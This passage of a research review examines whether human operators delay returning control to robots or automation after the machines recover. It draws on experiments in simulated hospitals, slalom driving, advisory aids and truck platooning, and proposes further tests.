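A real supervisor might also hand over control without much trust, out of curiosity or fatigue, and see the robot succeed. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens. On each of 60 trials in a simulated hospital, participants either let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steered it themselves, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made on its own. The researchers pooled the data from 16 people and fitted a model in which trust is either high or low.

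When people with low trust steered the robot themselves, their trust stayed low with an estimated probability of 1. When they sent the robot and it succeeded, their trust became high with an estimated probability of 0.21. Mode-dependent information would produce this pattern. But people with low trust still sent the robot on 51% of trials with deliveries to one room and 46% of trials with deliveries to several rooms.

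At those rates, if the robot became perfect, a person with low trust would need about ten trials on average to regain high trust, compared with about five for someone who always sent the robot. Manual control doubles the recovery time here but doesn't prevent recovery. If people with low trust sent the robot only once in 20 trials, the average would be about 95 trials.

It is hard to know how often people would try a distrusted robot outside this experiment. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. Sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as steering, yet people with low trust still sent it half the time. Perhaps they wanted to save effort. They might be less willing to send it in a real hospital, where a failed delivery could leave a patient without medicine.

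The model also infers trust partly from participants' choices. It estimates that people with high trust almost always send the robot, so it tends to treat a manual delivery as evidence of low trust. This may partly explain why it estimates a 0.86 probability that high trust turns low after a manual delivery. Participants' own ratings rose and fell with the model's estimates, which is some evidence that the hidden state is related to trust.

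Occasional choices against the trend can also prevent lasting differences between groups. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who work alone, accept an AI system's answer unchecked, or check it. Accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive to people when they see colleagues do it. In a simplified version, this feedback can hold a population in either of two states, but only if it is strong enough and the advantage of checking lies within a certain range. In the full simulation, populations that started with low and high trust ended in the same state at every feedback strength tested. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance, and changes over time in how much checking is worth. Self-reinforcing behaviour is therefore not enough to cause hysteresis.

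### A model that excludes hysteresis

In Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model, trust, perceived risk and workload each have a single threshold and change in the same way whoever is driving, so the previous driver can't affect who drives next.

The model matched the choice of driver more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 participants. This is weaker evidence against hysteresis than it may seem, because the model predicts no switches at all for three of the 13. Jeevanandam and Jain also fitted the model to the first half of the drive for seven of the people it described best, then used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them and between 36 and 67% for the other three. The automation never failed in this experiment, so nobody had to decide whether to return to it after a fault.

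Jeevanandam and Jain plan to let trust evolve differently depending on who is driving, to see whether this better describes the participants their model fit poorly. If trust changed much less during manual driving for those people, that would suggest that the information they receive depends on the driving mode. A fair comparison would also need a version of the model with two thresholds, since either change would make a driver slower to hand control back.

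## Has hysteresis been observed when operators choose between robot and manual control?

A direct test would have an operator supervise a robot at the same reliability twice, once after it has gotten worse and once after it has improved. For example, the grocery arm's reliability could fall from 98% to 90%, then later rise from 80% to 90%, holding at 90% each time while the supervisor decides who picks. The supervisor might leave the arm in control the first time but keep the joystick the second time. That difference is hysteresis in the strict sense if it lasts as long as the arm stays at 90%, and lag if it fades during that time.

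The experimenter also has to let supervisors switch freely and give half of them the rising sequence first, because practice or tiredness could otherwise explain the difference. See's experiment with the pasteurisation plant, which Gao and Lee used to fit their model, shows how a design can miss hysteresis. Faults in the automatic controllers grew over ten trials but were gone the next day, so operators experienced intermediate faults only while the faults were growing. Every trial also began in automatic control.

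### The slow return on the slalom course

The result closest to hysteresis comes from the slalom course. Chiou and colleagues write that once reliability improved, drivers waited longer to switch back to autonomy than they had waited to leave it. They attribute this to the 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues, not the 2013 one that added trust prompts, and don't report how long drivers waited. In the previous sentence, they write that drivers switched *to* autonomy when reliability dropped, but they presumably meant away from it. The abstract of the 2012 paper mentions only that drops in reliability affected how often and when drivers switched modes.

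In the follow-up on warnings, Kaniarasu and colleagues report that drivers took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode when reliability dropped in the middle of the run as when it dropped early. Both times are for leaving the mode, so they don't show how long drivers took to return to it.

It also seems to conflict with their own analysis of switches that followed a warning, where the slowest switches came after early drops. They conclude that drivers were slow to recognise an early drop, and so slow to leave the autonomous mode. But they label these switches "Auto", which could also mean the mode that drivers switched to. In that case, drivers were slow to return to autonomy after an early drop, which would fit the account by Chiou and colleagues and remove the conflict. The evidence is thin on either reading because, judging by the statistics, the analysis covered only about 32 switches,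 divided among six combinations of direction and reliability pattern.

The number of switches suggests that drivers did not abandon the autonomous mode for good. They made 125 switches in runs with an early drop, 181 with a middle drop and 94 with a late one. Since the two directions alternate, roughly half of these 400 switches must have been returns to the autonomous mode. Drivers probably went back to it because of their heavy workload, whatever they thought of it.

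Drivers could also have been slow to return to robot control because of how they learned about changes in reliability. They heard a message after every wrong turn, but the only sign of a recovery was that the wrong turns stopped. Suppose the robot gets half its turns right in a bad stretch and all of them right otherwise. One wrong turn then proves that a bad stretch has begun. A driver who thinks there is a 50% chance that it has ended needs to see five correct turns in a row to be 95% sure. Even an unbiased driver would therefore take longer to return to the robot than to leave it, and a driver who is steering by hand may not see any of the robot's turns.

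The 2012 design allows a cleaner comparison because the robot was reliable again by the end of a run with an early drop. If it was then as reliable as in runs without a drop, any difference in how much drivers used the autonomous mode would come from what had happened earlier. Testing whether the difference lasted would require drivers to continue for some time after the drop.

### An aid that got better or worse

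Holland and colleagues came closer to the ideal design, but they tested an aid that gave advice, not a robot that took control. Eighty people recruited online did the blue-or-orange task from Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, but gave a first answer before seeing the aid's recommendation and a final answer after it. Over six blocks, the aid's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half, so the two groups experienced the same levels in opposite order.

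The researchers measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Dependence followed the aid's reliability, rising by about 0.02 per block with the improving aid and falling by about 0.03 per block with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the interaction between group and block was (p < 0.001). Trust, by contrast, didn't significantly change over the blocks in either group or differ between the groups.

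One of Holland and colleagues' comparisons can serve as a test for hysteresis, although they weren't looking for it. If dependence lagged behind reliability or stuck at an earlier level, people with the worsening aid should have depended on it more at a given reliability than people with the improving aid, and their average dependence over all six levels should have been higher. The two averages barely differed (p = 0.78). If we treat the averages as equal and match the two trends by reliability instead of by block, the trends are never more than about 0.025 apart. With 40 people per group, a small lag could still have gone unnoticed.

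This evidence against hysteresis is weaker than it looks, because dependence could have followed reliability even if nobody noticed a change in the aid. Suppose people's first answers are right 70% of the time. They feel less sure when they are wrong, so they switch to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong and 25% when it was right. The table shows what happens as the aid improves and these rates stay the same.

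| Aid's reliability | Share of disagreements in which the aid is right | Share in which people switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 29.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 90% | 79% | 36.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 40.0% |

A better aid disagrees mostly with people who are wrong, and those people are more willing to switch. Measured dependence therefore rises by about 0.02 per block, as it did in the experiment. If this is what happened, people had no opinion of the aid that past experience could influence. Splitting the disagreements by whether the person's first answer was right would help separate this explanation from a real change in willingness to take advice.

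In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013) had 12 people steer a small, real robot through mazes of one-way arrows. A tablet on the robot showed recommended directions, which an experimenter secretly chose. Each person did four runs, with good directions in the first, poor ones in the next two and good ones again in the last. People ignored more directions during the poor runs, and both their trust and their willingness to follow the robot recovered in the last run, but none of these changes was significant. Several people rated their trust at 10 out of 10 after the first run, but nobody did after the last.

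This suggests that a bad spell has little lasting effect on whether people follow a robot's advice, but the evidence is weak. People ignored only 38 of 514 directions, partly because the robot gave new advice from wherever they had gone. The study also had no group with four good runs to show how trust would have changed without the bad spell.

### Experiments without a delay

Gao and Lee cite Victor Riley's 1994 dissertation and a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as cases where people did not delay using automation after it recovered. The 1993 paper is about complacency, the tendency to check automation too little, so it is only indirect evidence about when people switch a machine back on.

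Gao and Lee base their explanation for the conflict on a simulation. They suggest that only some operators could observe the automation without using it. The slalom course is consistent with this. Lewis, Sycara and Walker write in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the robot seemed to take its directions from labels on boxes, and its failures looked like misreadings. A driver steering by hand could read a label through the robot's camera, but probably didn't learn how the robot would have read it. In the maze and the colour task, where people did not show a clear delay, they saw the advice whether or not they took it. But the tasks also differed in workload, stakes and what people had to do, so visibility may not explain the different results.

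An earlier failure doesn't always stop people from relying on a robot again. Lewis and colleagues describe a staged fire evacuation in a real building, where people followed a guide robot that had already led them along a roundabout route, even if they rated it poorly. In earlier simulated evacuations by the same researchers, people were less willing to follow unreliable robots. A person in a smoky corridor may have no better option than the robot, but the supervisor of a grocery arm can always use the joystick.

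### Other reasons to return late

The effort of switching can cause hysteresis even when trust doesn't change. Under the grocery arm's scoring rule, letting the arm pick autonomously scores $7p-4$ points more on average than interrupting it, where $p$ is the arm's probability of success. Suppose switching control takes effort worth 5 points and the supervisor expects ten more picks under the same conditions. Handing over to the arm is worthwhile only if $10(7p-4)$ is more than 5, which means $p$ is above 64%. Taking over is worthwhile only if $10(7p-4)$ is below −5, which means $p$ is below 50%. Between 50% and 64%, whoever has control should keep it.

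Even a clear case of hysteresis would therefore not show that trust caused it. But the effort of switching doesn't by itself explain the slalom result, because it gives people as much reason to delay leaving autonomy as to delay returning to it. An experimenter could measure the role of effort by making the switch harder for some operators, for example by requiring three button presses instead of one.

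Caution can explain why operators switch to manual control quickly and return to the robot slowly. Increasing the loss for a failed pick from 4 points to 10 raises the threshold for relying on the arm from 57% to 77%. Suppose trust is at 50% after a fault, and each success closes 5% of the gap to 100%. The supervisor then needs to see four successes before relying on the arm again with the smaller loss, and 16 with the larger one, even though their trust changes in the same way. Lewis and colleagues report the same pattern in earlier research, where people who had lost trust in automation took longer to re-engage it when the risk was high.

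*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* found, however, that people don't always wait for enough evidence. After a repair, a few good attempts might therefore lead some supervisors to return to robot control too soon, while a few bad ones might keep others on manual control.

Self-confidence gained during manual control could also delay operators' return to automation. Gao and Lee report that in See's experiment, operators who could hear the plant became significantly more confident when they used manual control during faults in the automation. Trust in the automation then has to rise higher to exceed self-confidence. If this causes the delay, operators who practise manual control for an hour should return to automation later than those who rest for that hour.

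A heavy workload could speed or slow operators' return to the robot after it is repaired. Lewis and colleagues note that people rely too much on automation when they are busy, which would bring them back sooner. But busy operators may also fail to notice that the robot has improved. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding a second task before or after the repair. Adding it before would change how much people use the robot while it is faulty, and adding it afterwards would show whether the extra work speeds or slows their return.

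### When software decides

When software allocates control, a designer can build in hysteresis by setting two thresholds, so observing it would not be a discovery. It is more useful to ask whether the software and the person together produce history dependence that the designer didn't intend. For example, if the grocery arm's software requests help whenever trust seems low, the supervisor sees the arm make fewer picks on its own and has less reason to trust it again.

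Lewis and colleagues describe a system that combines the operator's and robot's commands, giving the operator's more weight when the operator's estimated trust is low. The system improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control and earlier models. This supports adjusting control to trust, but doesn't show how operators return to robot control after a failure.

A simple model, again made up for illustration, suggests what might happen. Suppose the robot's share of control equals trust $T$, and the operator learns about its reliability $R$ in proportion to that share:

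$$T_{k+1} = T_k + a\,T_k\,(R - T_k)$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 0.9, trust takes 24 steps to rise from 0.10 to 0.45, compared with six if the operator could learn from everything the robot did. Recovery is slow, but it happens from any starting level above zero. So sharing control can avoid the lock that an all-or-nothing switch creates, as long as the robot always keeps some influence and the operator can tell what it contributed.

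*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* tested adaptive software with people, but the software changed how much information the robot gave them, not who had control. Participants searched buildings in a simulation while a robot advised them to wear light or heavy armour. The software estimated trust from whether they agreed with this advice, and workload from how quickly they responded. According to the paper, adapting the information this way can improve the team's performance.

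Agreement is a risky measure of trust for a system that allocates control. In that simulation, searching in heavy armour took about 7 seconds. Searching in light armour took 3, but meeting gunmen added another 20. If the robot reported no gunmen and the participant thought it was 75% likely to be right, light armour would take 8 seconds on average, so the participant should wear heavy armour. The software would count this as disagreement and lower its estimate of trust. If it also allocated control, it might take work away from the robot because a mistake would add so much time, even though the participant's opinion of the robot had not changed.

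Simulations can explore such feedback but can't show that people respond as the model assumes. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) simulates a human driver leading an autonomous truck, with no human participants. The autonomous truck scores the driver's reliability and keeps a larger distance when the score is low. The simulated driver trusts the autonomous truck less when the distance differs from what they expect, and drives worse when that trust is low. The system therefore adjusts the distance between the trucks, not who drives.

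In one simulation, the driver makes an error for half a second. The distance grows from about 28 metres to between 37 and 38, and trust falls in both directions, then recovers. Li and colleagues warn that this feedback can turn a small error into a downward spiral. But with their published settings, the spiral can't last. Even if the driver's trust fell to zero, the second truck would settle at a distance of about 35 metres. The driver expects about 31, and a difference of that size scores 0.96 out of 1 in the model, so trust would rise again. Apart from random variation, the driver's trust has a single resting level of about 0.98. Li and colleagues leave asymmetric recovery and possible low-trust steady states to future work, so their simulation is not evidence for lasting hysteresis.

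### Showing what the robot would have done

If a repaired robot stays idle because the operator doesn't know it has improved, one remedy is to show what the robot would have done. While the operator works the joystick, the screen could mark where the arm would grip each item. The operator could then notice an improvement without giving up control.

*Why So Cynical?* comes close to testing this idea with an experiment on trust between strangers, in which fuller feedback made people less cynical. Gao and Lee's simulation also predicts a faster return when operators can always see the automation. In the colour task, however, participants saw the aid's answer on every trial and their trust still didn't follow its reliability, perhaps partly because they never learned the correct answer.

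The display also can't always show whether a planned action would have worked. An arrow is enough to show whether the robot would have turned the right way at a junction, but a picture of the arm's planned grip doesn't show whether the item would have slipped. To test that, the arm has to make some real picks, perhaps with unbreakable goods.

Extra information can also increase drivers' workload, as the confidence indicator did in the 2013 slalom experiment. An indicator that appears only while the robot is failing, as Yanco recommends, could help a driver decide when to leave the autonomous mode. It would help the driver decide when to return only if it kept monitoring the robot during manual driving and the driver knew this. The driver could then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the robot was no longer failing, rather than wonder whether the display was off.

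Chiou and colleagues may already have data showing whether operators return to autonomy promptly when they can see that the robot has recovered. In each of their trials, random noise disrupted the autonomous robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds. Operators could see the noise on the map, so someone driving by hand could probably see when it stopped. The researchers analysed the number of switches and the share of time in autonomy, but not how long operators took to return to autonomy after the noise ended. Showing that visibility affected those times would require a second group whose map hid the noise.

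The slalom robot would suit a fuller test. During manual driving, half the drivers would see an arrow showing the robot's intended turn at each box, and half would not. The robot would become unreliable and then recover without an announcement. If missing information causes the delay, drivers with the arrow should return to robot control sooner. If both groups return equally late, caution, effort or self-confidence would be a more likely cause. The researchers would also have to keep the robot's reliability constant long enough to see whether the drivers who left it eventually come back, to find out whether any remaining difference is lasting hysteresis.
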